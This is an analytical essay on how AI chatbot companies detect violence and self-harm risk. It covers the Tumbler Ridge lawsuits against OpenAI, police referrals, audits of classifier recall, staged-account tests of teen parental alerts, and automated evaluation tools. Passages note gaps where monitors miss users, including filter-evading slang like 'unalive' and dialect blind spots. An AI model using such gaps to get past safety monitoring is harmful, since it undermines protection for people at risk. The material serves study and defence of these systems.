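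In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a letter to a local newspaper that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). Victims and their families filed seven lawsuits in California later that month, and people who had been at the school filed 30 more on 2 September. British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman on 21 September. The province wants damages for its recovery costs and a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it handles conversations that could lead to violence.

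### What OpenAI admits and what the plaintiffs allege

No court has ruled on the claims in the right-hand column below.

| Question | OpenAI's account | The plaintiffs' account |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI notice the account? | Yes, its system flagged the account and OpenAI banned it | The same |
| How dangerous did the conversations look? | They broke the rules but fell short of the threshold for a referral | Investigators saw a credible threat of gun violence against real people |
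| Who decided against a referral? | Not its chief global affairs officer, and public relations played no part | Executives overruled investigators who wanted to tell the RCMP |
| What about the second account? | OpenAI learned of it only after the attack | OpenAI failed to act on it |
| Should OpenAI have told the police? | Altman regrets that it didn't, but the company denies any legal duty | Yes, and a call could have prevented the attack |

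The claim that executives overruled the investigators appears in many of the complaints, but these are not independent confirmations. The Star's *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman* (2026) reports that one of the April complaints drew the claim from a February Wall Street Journal article. British Columbia's complaint also cites the Journal's reporting, along with whistleblowers, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

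The September complaints go further and blame Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, or someone who reports to him. They say this "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes without direct knowledge. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, calling it "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision. The quoted denial doesn't cover whether the investigators recommended a referral, which matters more for judging the procedure.

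British Columbia argues in its complaint that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". This will be hard to prove, because the police would have needed grounds to act in June 2025, and their action would have had to remain effective until February. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that OpenAI wants the cases heard in British Columbia, partly because they involve the province's police, mental-health care, gun regulation and schools. Any protection resulting from a call would also have depended on those services.

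OpenAI also defends the chatbot's replies, telling the court that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These counts don't help much in judging whether OpenAI should have called the police, and the refusals could support the plaintiffs' case. When a user keeps asking after hundreds of refusals, that is a good reason for a person to look again, particularly if many of the refusals came on the second account, although the user may have a harmless purpose such as designing a game.

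The public may soon be able to compare the conversations with OpenAI's criteria. On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that the conversations quoted in the complaints could not stay sealed. She allowed narrow redactions, including for instructions on making weapons, and postponed a decision on the complete logs.

### From detection to referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes four stages:

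1. Automated systems look for possible violence. They include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with known harmful ones.
2. Trained reviewers read the flagged activity along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the case, find a breach of the rules or send it on for closer review. OpenAI aims to ban an account immediately for a serious enough breach, and users can appeal.
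3. Investigators look more deeply at a small number of cases that may involve serious real-world harm, and assess the overall risk with structured criteria.
4. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

A ban depends on whether the user broke a rule, which reviewers can often determine from the text. To decide whether to refer the user to the police, they have to judge what the user may do next. Banning someone without calling the police is therefore consistent, although a ban for violent content may leave nobody monitoring a dangerous person.

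OpenAI doesn't list the structured criteria or explain how much each counts, so outsiders can't tell whether the fault lay in the June 2025 rule or in how reviewers applied it. Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, saw problems in how OpenAI assessed the credibility and imminence of threats. He told The Logic that "properly administered" assessments could prevent future tragedies.

### When the user names no target, means or time

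The looser criteria allow for a user who may be dangerous without ever stating all three of an attack's target, means and timing. A rule that required all three would exclude someone who had described a weapon and a date but not a victim.

To see what loosening such a rule can do, suppose reviewers read conversations from 40 people who are planning an attack and 10,000 who are not. Each of the three details appears in half of the dangerous conversations and a tenth of the harmless ones, independently of the others.

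| Rule | Dangerous people referred | Harmless people referred | Share of referrals that are correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All three details | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| At least two details | 20 | 280 | 7% |

The looser rule finds 15 more dangerous people and reports 270 more harmless ones, or 18 for each extra dangerous person found. By the cost rule, the looser rule is worth adopting only if failing to report a dangerous person is more than 18 times as bad as reporting a harmless one. Many people would accept that ratio for a mass shooting if a police report usually prevented the attack and did little harm to an innocent person, but neither assumption is safe.

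If a user hasn't named a target, OpenAI's reviewers can look for other evidence of danger, such as a grievance that grows over several weeks. The number of extra false alarms depends on how good that evidence is.

Timing remains the hardest of the three to assess. The attack came eight months after the ban, so in June 2025 it was not imminent in the usual sense. Yet OpenAI concluded that it would refer the same account under its new criteria. Either the conversations suggested an earlier attack that never happened, or "imminent" now covers people who have no date in mind. A company that uses the broader meaning should explain it in its criteria, because reviewers who take "imminent" literally will keep dismissing such cases.

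### How threat assessors use behaviour and context

Schools, police forces and employers use threat assessment to judge whether someone is moving towards violence. Assessors distinguish between making a threat and posing one, as two invented messages show:

- "My landlord has put the rent up again. I'm going to kill him."
- "I walk past her office every morning now, so I know when she's alone. I've arranged who gets the dog."

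The first user makes a threat but is probably not dangerous. The second threatens nobody, but has been watching a particular person and seems to expect not to come home. A classifier that learned to recognise threatening words would wrongly rank the first user as the greater risk.

The US Secret Service and Department of Education studied 37 school attacks that took place between 1974 and 2000. In most, the attacker had told someone about the idea or plan, usually a friend or schoolmate, but few attackers had threatened their targets directly. Some people may now tell a chatbot about similar ideas or plans, which is a good reason for reviewers to read more than the flagged message.

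An assessment team also asks about past violence, access to weapons, recent losses and the people who might calm the person down. A school can ask teachers and parents, and the police can often check gun records. A chatbot company has only the conversations, even if its reviewers can see several months of them, and it can't check whether what the user writes is true. The second user may be inventing a character, or may pass that office on the way to work and have a dog that needs a new home.

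The company can therefore do only the first part of a threat assessment. Someone else has to do the rest, so a referral, like a stored safety note, should include what the user wrote and not just a verdict. Officers who are told only "high risk of violence" may arrive expecting a fight.

### The clinician's duty to protect

The therapist's duty to protect comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969, a student told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, who could be identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her about two months later. In 1976 the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person.

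In its motion to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI denies that it has the duty of a psychotherapist "whose patient makes a serious threat against a readily identifiable person", as Bot Mutiny reports. A therapist knows who the patient is, can ask questions and has chosen to treat them, whereas OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and its employees will never read most of their conversations.

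The comparison with clinicians is more persuasive once a case reaches OpenAI's investigators. By then, trained staff have read one person's conversations and must decide whether other people are in danger, which puts them much closer to a clinician's position. OpenAI's criteria also go further than the duty it rejects, because they allow a referral even when the user has identified no victim. That doesn't prove a legal duty, since a company may choose to do more than the law requires.

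정 (2026), a Korean lawyer, points out in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* that OpenAI's threshold is only an internal standard. A court that found a duty of care would still have to decide whether the threshold was good enough. Its decision could affect other cases, such as a lawsuit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which OpenAI has also denied a duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

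*Tarasoff* also shows that calling the police may not be enough. The police got a call in 1969, but the patient still killed the woman he had threatened. A therapist today can warn the intended victim as well, but a chatbot company often can't, because it may know only that a user hates "my boss" or "everyone at that school".

### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, a little more than two a day. It said the referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no figure for earlier quarters and no breakdown by country. The company also did not report how many cases involved a threat to a specific person or led to an arrest.

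Without data on outcomes, a count of 200 referrals could come from a very good system or a very bad one. If 300 users were planning violence and 150 of the referrals concerned them, precision would be 75% and recall 50%. If only 25 users were planning violence and 20 of the referrals concerned them, precision would be 10% and recall 80%. A rise next quarter would be just as hard to interpret, because it could come from an increase in dangerous users, better detection or looser criteria. Facebook's count of more than 1,000 wellness checks had the same weakness.

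OpenAI linked to two news stories as evidence, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and one about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The authorities accused the farmer of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

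If he was held continuously, the arrest took place around 20 June, so this referral can't be one of the 200 from the third quarter. The arrest doesn't show whether the police saved a child's life or jailed a man for something he would never have done. His lawyer also argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages and left out ChatGPT's replies. Without those, investigators may not be able to tell whether "Yes, that's the plan" refers to something the user raised or to a story scene the chatbot had just proposed. Omitting the replies limits what the police learn about a user, but it may also remove the evidence that would clear him.

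OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. It has promised "relevant data" but hasn't named any particular measures. The most useful measures would be how often the police found other evidence of a plan, how often they closed a case as harmless, and how many people they detained or injured. The company should also report how many cases its investigators considered but didn't refer, and check whether any of those users later attacked someone. Nobody can know what would have happened without a referral, so the best evidence of a disrupted plot would be something the police found independently, such as a written plan or a stockpile of weapons.

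### Ending chats and pausing accounts

OpenAI announced two automatic responses in the same October post. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat that shows signs of someone fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. If it ends several of a user's chats for this reason, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that OpenAI hasn't defined the warning signs and has said only that the rollout of both measures will start within weeks.

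These responses fall between a careful reply and a ban in severity. A false alarm that interrupts a crime novelist's chat is only annoying. It does more harm to someone with unwanted thoughts of hurting people, who may take the ended chat as proof that they are dangerous. If a chatbot can tell fear of becoming violent from interest in violence, it would do better to keep that person talking.

Neither measure protects a possible victim directly. Ending a chat stops ChatGPT from helping with a plan, but it also cuts off evidence about the plan, and the user can move to another service. OpenAI describes something similar in a court filing. After a series of safety-focused replies in late 2025, Van Rootselaar complained about the newer model and wrote that she would use a different AI. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. OpenAI offers this as evidence that its updates made violent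 content harder to get, and it may well be, but it doesn't show that she became less dangerous.

Pausing or banning an account should therefore prompt a reviewer to read the case, not close it. For teenagers, OpenAI's alerts to parents about banned accounts partly meet the need to tell someone else, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that the company is working on a similar alert for pauses.

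### The case against more police reports

The Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026) thinks in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that governments are drawing the wrong lesson from Tumbler Ridge. He accepts that, in hindsight, a report to the police would have been better than a ban, but he objects to lowering the reporting standard for everyone on that basis. Users could face police investigations over private writing, and companies would have more reason to watch them. The same standard could then spread to emails, text messages and documents stored online, because technology companies handle nearly everything people write.

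The gravest risk to an innocent user is an armed response. In 2017, police in Wichita, Kansas, shot dead an unarmed man after a hoax caller reported a hostage-taking at his address. A chatbot company's report would be sincere, but officers who hear that someone is planning a massacre may arrive just as frightened. Companies can reduce the danger by sending cases to specialist threat-assessment units where these exist and by stating plainly what they don't know, but they can't control which officers respond. Even an alert meant for teachers can lead to arrest and detention, as it did for a 13-year-old in Tennessee after school software flagged a joke.

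People may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they expect the police to read the conversation, and someone angry enough to imagine killing a relative might have calmed down by talking about it. A dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* made this objection about therapy in 1976. In a 2014 paper, the economist Griffin Edwards compared US states and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn of threats raised homicides by about 5%, perhaps because patients said less or therapists avoided dangerous ones. One comparison of states isn't conclusive, and few people regard ChatGPT as they would a therapist, but more reporting could plausibly lead to more deaths.

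Bias can enter when the classifier flags a message and again when a reviewer reads it. Maarten Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that classifiers for abusive language were more likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. A threat detector might make the same mistake with rap lyrics or with slang in which "kill" means "defeat". Reviewers may read the same sentence differently if the user has a foreign name. A company can check for classifier bias by comparing how often reviewers dismiss flags in different languages and dialects. It can reduce reviewer bias by hiding names and nationalities until reviewers have assessed the text.

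Supporters of more reporting reply that the people in danger also have rights and never agreed to let a company weigh their lives against its users' privacy. Evan Solomon said Canadians expect AI companies to escalate credible warning signs "in a timely and responsible way", according to Bloomberg Law's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the underlying problem is self-regulation, because only those who profit from the product examine the safety systems.

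Marple wants companies to be legally required to report violent threats, whereas Geist would first require them to publish their policies and their yearly totals of disclosures to the police. The two positions are fairly close, because Geist would let governments set uniform standards if the published ones prove too strict, and companies would need published criteria to know what a legal duty to report covered. The drawback of publishing criteria is that a dangerous user could read them and leave out the details that lead to a referral. Criteria based on behaviour over many conversations would be harder to avoid than a list of required details.

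정 describes a liability paradox in which a company that looks for danger may bear more responsibility than one that never looks, because it can no longer claim ignorance. It may also face legal trouble whether or not it reports a threat. Under Korean law, for instance, a company that stays silent risks a negligence claim, while one that hands over a conversation may have to show that the threat to life was urgent enough to justify disclosing personal data. A company could avoid much of this legal risk by switching off its classifier.

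A law that only punishes companies for ignoring what they find would strengthen the incentive not to look. US law already works this way for child sexual abuse images, which online services must report if they find them but need not search for. Many large companies search anyway, but they have reputations to protect, and a small chatbot company may not. Legislators could instead require every large service to run reasonable detection and protect it from liability when it follows published criteria in good faith. A company would then gain nothing by not looking, though it might refer too many people to the police if the law protected only referrals and not careful decisions against referring someone.

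정 proposes that companies settle in advance how specific and imminent a threat must be before they report it to the police, and who decides. They would also keep a tamper-proof record of each decision. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, such a record could show whether investigators recommended calling the RCMP, who disagreed, and why.

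## Finding out what a working detector misses

Even a complete record of decisions about flags leaves out the conversations the classifier didn't flag. Suppose the classifier flags 1,000 conversations and reviewers confirm 270 of them. The company knows its precision is 27%, but it can't calculate recall without knowing how many true cases are among the unflagged conversations. Recall is 90% if there are 30 and about 8% if there are 3,000.

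Lawsuits and news reports reveal a few misses, usually the worst ones and long after they happened. To find more, a company can run a second detector over the same conversations or have clinicians read a random sample. Outsiders can also test the system with conversations they write themselves.

### How a second detector finds misses

A second detector, such as an LLM judge, can be slower and more expensive than the classifier because it doesn't have to run in real time. Clinicians only need to read the conversations that the judge flagged and the classifier did not.

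The overlap between the two detectors also gives an estimate of recall. Suppose the judge finds 100 true cases and the classifier caught 80 of them. If the two make their mistakes independently, the classifier's recall is about 80%, even if the judge found only half of all the cases. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking some fish and checking how many of the next catch are marked. The estimate will be too high if both detectors miss the same hints, as two language models may well do.

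Stamatis and colleagues used a judge in this way to audit Ash, the mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI. They drew 10,000 conversations at random from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December. The judge labelled each conversation four times for suicidal ideation or self-injury. Two psychologists read the possible misses, and a third settled the 3% of cases where they disagreed.

| | September | December | Total |
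|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judge's votes needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Of these, the classifier also caught | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Psychologists found no risk | 231 | 33 | 264 |
| Psychologists confirmed a miss | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Confirmed misses where the chatbot gave no crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The team raised the number of votes in December because the September rule produced more false alarms than the psychologists could keep up with. As a result, the psychologists confirmed a miss in 51% of the conversations they read, up from 16%.

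A stricter rule can also hide misses that only one or two of the four runs would have picked up. To check for these, the team looked at the 318 September conversations with one or two votes and found none in which both the classifier and the chatbot had failed to offer help. That is reassuring about the two safeguards together, but it doesn't show how many of the 318 the classifier missed.

### Three conversations about self-injury

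In three conversations, neither safeguard offered crisis resources. In one, the user wrote "SH", a common abbreviation for self-harm, near the end of the session, but its meaning there was ambiguous. In another, the chatbot persuaded the user to commit to contacting a person but gave no helpline number. It recommended a helpline two sessions later. In the third, the chatbot talked the user through an urge to self-harm without mentioning any crisis service. That user had received crisis resources a week earlier, received them again three days later, and wrote afterwards that the urge had gone away.

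Only the first looks like a failure to notice the problem. In the other two, the chatbot recognised the problem and responded to it but gave no number to call. Counting all three as failures is strict, but it means the team doesn't have to decide which omissions were excusable.

Stamatis and colleagues divide the three failures by the 800 conversations that the judge flagged, which gives 0.38%. But the psychologists considered 264 of those conversations harmless, and the classifier had already caught another 456. For someone whose danger the classifier has missed, the more relevant figure is 3 of the remaining 80, or about 4%.

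### The rule of three

A random sample can reveal cases that both the classifier and a second detector miss. Clinicians read 600 of the 20,000 conversations without knowing how the judge or the classifier had labeled them, and found suicidal ideation or self-injury in six (1%). The chatbot had given crisis resources in all six. The judge had flagged all six, along with five harmless conversations.

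Finding no failures in 600 conversations doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This shortcut, called the rule of three, gives an upper limit of 0.5% for 600 conversations.

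That rate is a share of all conversations, and only about 1% of them involved any risk. In 20,000 conversations, a rate of 0.5% would mean 100 failures among roughly 200 true cases. The six true cases in the sample lead to a similar conclusion. The shortcut is inaccurate for so few cases, but under the full formula, no failures in six cases is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%. The sample therefore rules out little more than a chatbot that ignores most people at risk.

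The judge's perfect score is just as uncertain. The published 95% interval for its recall runs from 54% to 100%, because a judge that found only 54% of cases would still have a 2.5% chance of finding all six. Stamatis and colleagues calculate that if recall were 54%, there would be five or six failures in the 20,000 conversations instead of three. This assumes the judge misses failures no more often than other true cases, but it may well misjudge a conversation that a classifier and a chatbot have already misjudged.

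More reading would narrow these intervals, but slowly. To find 60 true cases at a prevalence of 1%, clinicians would have to read about 6,000 conversations. A team can save effort by reading more of the messages that scored just below the threshold, where misses should be most common. But the low-scoring messages remain a problem because there are so many of them. Suppose 990,000 of a million messages have low scores, and clinicians read 500 of these without finding a miss. By the rule of three, up to 0.6% of all the low-scoring messages could still be misses, or about 5,900 messages. That is nearly twelve times the 500 true cases expected in the whole million at OpenAI's estimate of prevalence.

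### Recall of the Ash classifier alone

The audit reports how well Ash's two safeguards worked together but gives no recall for the classifier. The following figures are reconstructed from the published counts.

The classifier caught 456 of the conversations that the judge flagged and missed 80 that psychologists confirmed. If all 456 were true cases, its recall was

456 ÷ (456 + 80) = 85%

This is an upper limit, because clinicians never checked the 456, and each false alarm among them would lower the result. It also rests on the assumption that the judge was no more likely to overlook cases the classifier had caught than cases it had missed.

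The random sample gives another way to estimate recall. If 1% of the 20,000 conversations were true cases, there were about 200. The classifier missed at least 80 of them, so it caught at most 120, a recall of at most 60%. But the 1% estimate comes from only six cases, and the true prevalence could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 2.2%. At 2%, there would have been 400 true cases, and recall could have been as high as 80%.

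The 60% figure is probably too low. It would mean that only 26% of the conversations flagged by both detectors were true cases, hardly more than the 23% that psychologists confirmed among those flagged by the judge alone. Agreement between two detectors should raise the share of true cases by more than that. December's stricter rule allows a narrower estimate. If the 156 conversations that both detectors flagged were true cases at least as often as the 68 that psychologists read, the classifier caught between 80 and 156 true cases and missed 35, which puts its recall between 70% and 82%. Even this range may be too high, since the three-vote rule tends to select conversations in which the signs are clear.

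Ash's classifier is itself a cascade, and the counts don't show whether its fast first stage failed to flag the 80 conversations or its slower second stage cleared them. Slingshot AI could check its logs to learn which stage to retrain.

Outsiders can't check any of this, because the conversations are private. Caitlin Stamatis, the lead author, and three of her five co-authors work for Slingshot AI. In the audit's favour, they published the three failures and enough detail for a reader to calculate a recall that looks much worse than the headline result.

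### Cases the definition leaves out

Every recall figure depends on what counts as a true case. The team also published the Ash judge's instructions, which warn that false alarms are "deeply harmful" to users. They tell the judge not to flag "I hate living" when it expresses distress about a situation rather than a wish to die. They also count it as strong protection when a user says they would never act on their thoughts. That is usually enough to leave the conversation unflagged, even if the user has a passive wish to be dead.

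The clinicians who read the 600 conversations used the same definition. Their agreement with the judge shows that the judge applied the definition well, but the audit would still miss people whom the definition excludes. For example, a user who writes "I wish I were dead, but I'd never actually do it" could count as harmless at every stage of the audit. CRADLE Bench counts a passive wish to be dead as a crisis, so applying its definition to the same conversations would probably reveal more misses.

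The judge's instructions included a line saying that the classifier had not flagged the conversation, which may also have biased the judge. In fact, the classifier had caught more than half of the conversations that the judge went on to flag. A judge told that another system found nothing may be less likely to flag a conversation itself. The team could test this by deleting the line and running the judge again.

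### Parental alerts in ChatGPT for Teens

Outsiders without access to real conversations can write test conversations themselves. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes more than 4,000 prompts that testers sent to ChatGPT before and after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers on 18 August 2026. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, which reviews media and technology for families.

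To test the alerts, the testers created more than a dozen accounts with no history and linked each to a parent's account. They posed as four teenagers (one suicidal, one self-harming and two with eating disorders) in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. The danger was explicit from the first few exchanges of every conversation, but no alert arrived for any of them.

Four alerts did arrive during longer tests. Before the launch, one account sent 990 prompts over several weeks, including 541 that psychiatrists had judged in advance to warrant a crisis referral. It produced two alerts, one three hours and the other three days after the first such prompt. After the launch, another account sent 450 prompts, 251 of which warranted a referral, and also produced two alerts, each within an hour of testing on the topic. The post-launch alerts were faster than those in a November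 2025 test by Common Sense Media, which took from 24 to more than 48 hours when they came at all, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*.

The institute concludes that alerts seem to depend on an account's history of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious a single conversation is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework would get little protection in a first crisis.

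OpenAI disputes the test. It told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before a parent can receive alerts. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that the company thinks "the bulk" of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were active. The institute checked and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and it stands by its interpretation.

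The institute doesn't report how many accounts were in each group. If only six had been linked for long enough, a system that sends alerts for up to 39% of such conversations could still have sent none. Even 39% would be a poor result for explicit statements about suicide. The delay is itself a weakness, because a parent who links the accounts during a crisis gets no alerts for the first few hours. OpenAI added the requirement to its help pages only after reviewing the institute's draft.

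The longer tests don't prove that history is the cause either. Those accounts had been linked for weeks and had sent hundreds of prompts, so they also had many more chances to set off an alert. A fairer comparison would be to link two groups of accounts, one with a sensitive history and one without, wait a day, and then hold the same conversation on both.

One of the invented teenagers lives with an abusive father, and a tester wrote that her father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. A careful reviewer might decide not to send that alert, so its absence isn't clearly a mistake.

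### More than one in four referrals missed

The institute also checked whether ChatGPT's replies referred users to help. Psychiatrists had decided that 201 of the institute's 390 mental-health prompts warranted a crisis referral. After the launch, 74% of the replies to these prompts named a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource. The institute's summary gives the other 26% as "more than one in four". The share naming a resource was 77% before the launch, so the overall change was small.

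The results varied widely by topic. In both periods, 88% of replies about suicide and self-harm named some resource, but the share that included a hotline fell from 88% to 77%. For depression, that share fell from 63% to 3%. ChatGPT offered a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which warranted one.

After the launch, 94% of the replies included advice to speak to a trusted adult, but this advice didn't count as a referral. The 26% is therefore not the share of teenagers in crisis whom ChatGPT ignored. It also doesn't measure how well the classifier behind the alerts works, because ChatGPT can write a poor reply to a message that the classifier has flagged.

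OpenAI replied that its own larger-scale data showed more hotline resources appearing for users under 18 during the period (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). The share of missed crises could still have risen, because the increase in displays could have come from more teenagers using ChatGPT or from more needless referrals like those for ADHD.

Fewer replies also contained questions after the launch, which could make detection harder. Nearly all replies to the 201 prompts had contained a question before it, often a safety check such as whether the teenager felt faint, but only 13% did afterwards. Without such questions, a conversation may never contain enough evidence for a flag.

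The Youth AI Safety Institute takes money from philanthropy and from industry, including companies whose products it evaluates, and says it keeps full editorial control. ABC News reports that OpenAI is among Common Sense Media's funders. If anything, that funding would be a motive for leniency, but the institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off it. The institute's methods are a better reason for caution, because it didn't calculate how well its scorers agreed, and an update to the underlying model between July and September could explain some of the differences between the two periods.

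### What staged accounts can and can't show

Testers know which staged conversations should cause a response, which avoids the main difficulty with real ones. Staged conversations also test the whole process, from the classifier through human review to the parent's inbox, so a failure at any stage shows up as a missing alert.

But the institute can't tell from a missing alert which stage failed. The classifier may have scored the conversation too low, a reviewer may have dismissed it, or the link between the accounts may not have been active. OpenAI can look this up. An account that covers 13 clinical conditions in a few weeks also doesn't resemble any real teenager's, so a reviewer might reasonably suspect a test.

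Staged accounts can't show how many real users the system misses, or how many harmless conversations it flags. The testers decide how openly the invented users talk. Explicit statements are the easiest to detect, so a system that misses them has a serious problem. But a system that catches them may still miss a teenager who only hints.

Some misses happen before the classifier has any role. Over seven days, testers posing as young teenagers sent about 1,000 prompts from several accounts registered to 19-year-olds, sometimes giving their age as 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never switched the accounts to the version for teenagers. OpenAI told Fried that its age prediction can take up to two weeks, so the test may have been too short. But until the switch, a child using an adult account doesn't get the full teenage protections, however good the classifier is.

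A company can learn more by running staged tests on itself. Airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to check whether screeners notice them. A chatbot company could insert staged conversations into its live traffic and record where each one stops. Reviewers shouldn't know which conversations are staged, and the company should keep the number small because reviewing them takes time away from real cases.

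### VERA-MH and ASTRA

Human testers can hold only a limited number of conversations, so VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) automates the testing. One language model plays a user at some level of suicide risk, a chatbot replies, and an LLM judge scores the chatbot on whether it detects the risk, asks about it, guides the user to human help, stays supportive and respects the limits of AI.

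*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* compared the judge with clinicians on 90 simulated conversations. Three clinicians rated each conversation, and the agreement among them was 0.77 (Krippendorff's alpha). The judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.81 with GPT-4o as the judge, and between 0.77 and 0.82 across four models. By this measure, the judge agreed with the clinicians' consensus about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other.

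Overall agreement was high, but the four judges each missed between 15% and 23% of the 106 ratings of "high potential for harm" in the clinicians' consensus. The judge also seemed to agree with clinicians less when the simulated user was at lower risk or disclosed little, although these groups were too small for a firm conclusion. A classifier most needs checking on such conversations.

The clinicians faulted the chatbots for failing to notice risk in only 4 of 270 ratings, but in 144 they found that the chatbot hadn't checked whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. Chatbots may therefore notice a hint of risk without asking the question that would provide clearer evidence.

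The simulated users were only moderately realistic. Clinicians rated the way these users communicated 2.9 out of 5 on average. A user's openness matched the instructions in only 37% of ratings, so a model told to play someone hiding suicidal thoughts may often have done so unconvincingly. All the raters worked for Spring Health, the mental-health company that also employed the study's authors.

*Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, 2026) describes ASTRA, a tool that checks finished conversations for eight problems, four in the user's behaviour and four in the AI therapist's. It gives GPT-5-chat a written definition of each problem. Three clinicians wrote 100 test transcripts and aimed to make half of the risks subtle. ASTRA's agreement with human raters ranged from a kappa of 0.65 to a perfect 1.00 across the categories and two versions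 of the prompt.

ASTRA found every transcript in which the user had thoughts of self-harm, though the published interval of 84% to 100% implies that there were only 21 of them. It did worse at judging the AI therapist, missing about a quarter of the inadequate responses to self-harm. This second result matters more to a company that wants to know whether its chatbot responds adequately when its classifier misses a case. Across all categories, 16% of the transcripts contained at least one miss.

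The human raters and ASTRA used the same written instructions, and VERA-MH's judge and clinicians used the same scoring form. As in the Ash audit, agreement shows that a model can apply a definition much as trained people do. Both tools could help find misses in real conversations, but neither study tested its tool on real ones.

### Dialects, languages and private codes

A single recall figure can hide poor recall for one group. Suppose 90% of true cases come from people who write standard English, and the classifier catches 89% of them. The other 10% come from people who write in a dialect, and it catches only half of those. Overall recall would still be 85%.

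A random sample seldom reveals such a gap either. If a tenth of Ash's users wrote in the dialect, about 60 of the 600 conversations would be theirs, and the team would expect less than one true case among them. The team would have to take a separate, much larger sample of that group's conversations.

Signs of distress appear to differ between groups. In 2024, Sunny Rai and colleagues compared the social media posts of Black and white Americans who had reported how depressed they were. White participants with more severe depression used words like "I" and "me" more often, but Black participants with more severe depression did not. Models that predicted depression from language did poorly for Black participants, even when trained only on Black people's posts. Depression is not the same as urgent risk, and a large language model may pick up signs that these simpler models couldn't. But the result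 suggests that adding training examples from a group won't always be enough to improve detection for that group, because the signs that help with one group may not exist in another.

Codes and abbreviations cause a different kind of miss. A judge can interpret a private code, like the Ash user's shapes and colours, only if its input includes the user's explanation. Shared slang is easier to handle because a team can add it to the training data once they know about it. For example, many people write "unalive" to get around filters on social networks.

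Paired messages offer a direct test. A team can take messages that the classifier already catches and have people rewrite them in their own dialect, language or slang without changing the meaning:

- "I don't want to be alive any more."
- "ngl i wanna unalive fr"

If the second version scores much lower, the classifier has learned the wording better than the meaning. Machine translation is a poor substitute for native speakers because it tends to produce textbook sentences that people in distress are unlikely to type. The same people should also rewrite harmless messages. Otherwise, the team may fix the misses by flagging everyone who writes in that style, including people who use "I'm dead" as slang for finding something funny.

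## Adding a new kind of harm without too many false alarms

A classifier misses some people because it wasn't designed to detect the kind of danger they're in. A teenager who writes "I fainted again at practice and I still can't let myself eat" may be seriously ill, but she hasn't mentioned suicide, self-harm or violence. To detect her message, the company has to add a new category to the classifier, which will also flag harmless messages that weren't flagged before. If those false alarms fill the review queue, reviewers will take longer to reach the suicidal users the classifier already detects.

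### How OpenAI added psychosis, mania and emotional reliance

OpenAI followed five steps when it added psychosis, mania and emotional reliance to its safety work in October 2025:

1. Define the problem by mapping the different kinds of potential harm.
2. Begin to measure it with tests, real conversations and user research.
3. Ask outside mental health and safety experts to review the definitions and policies.
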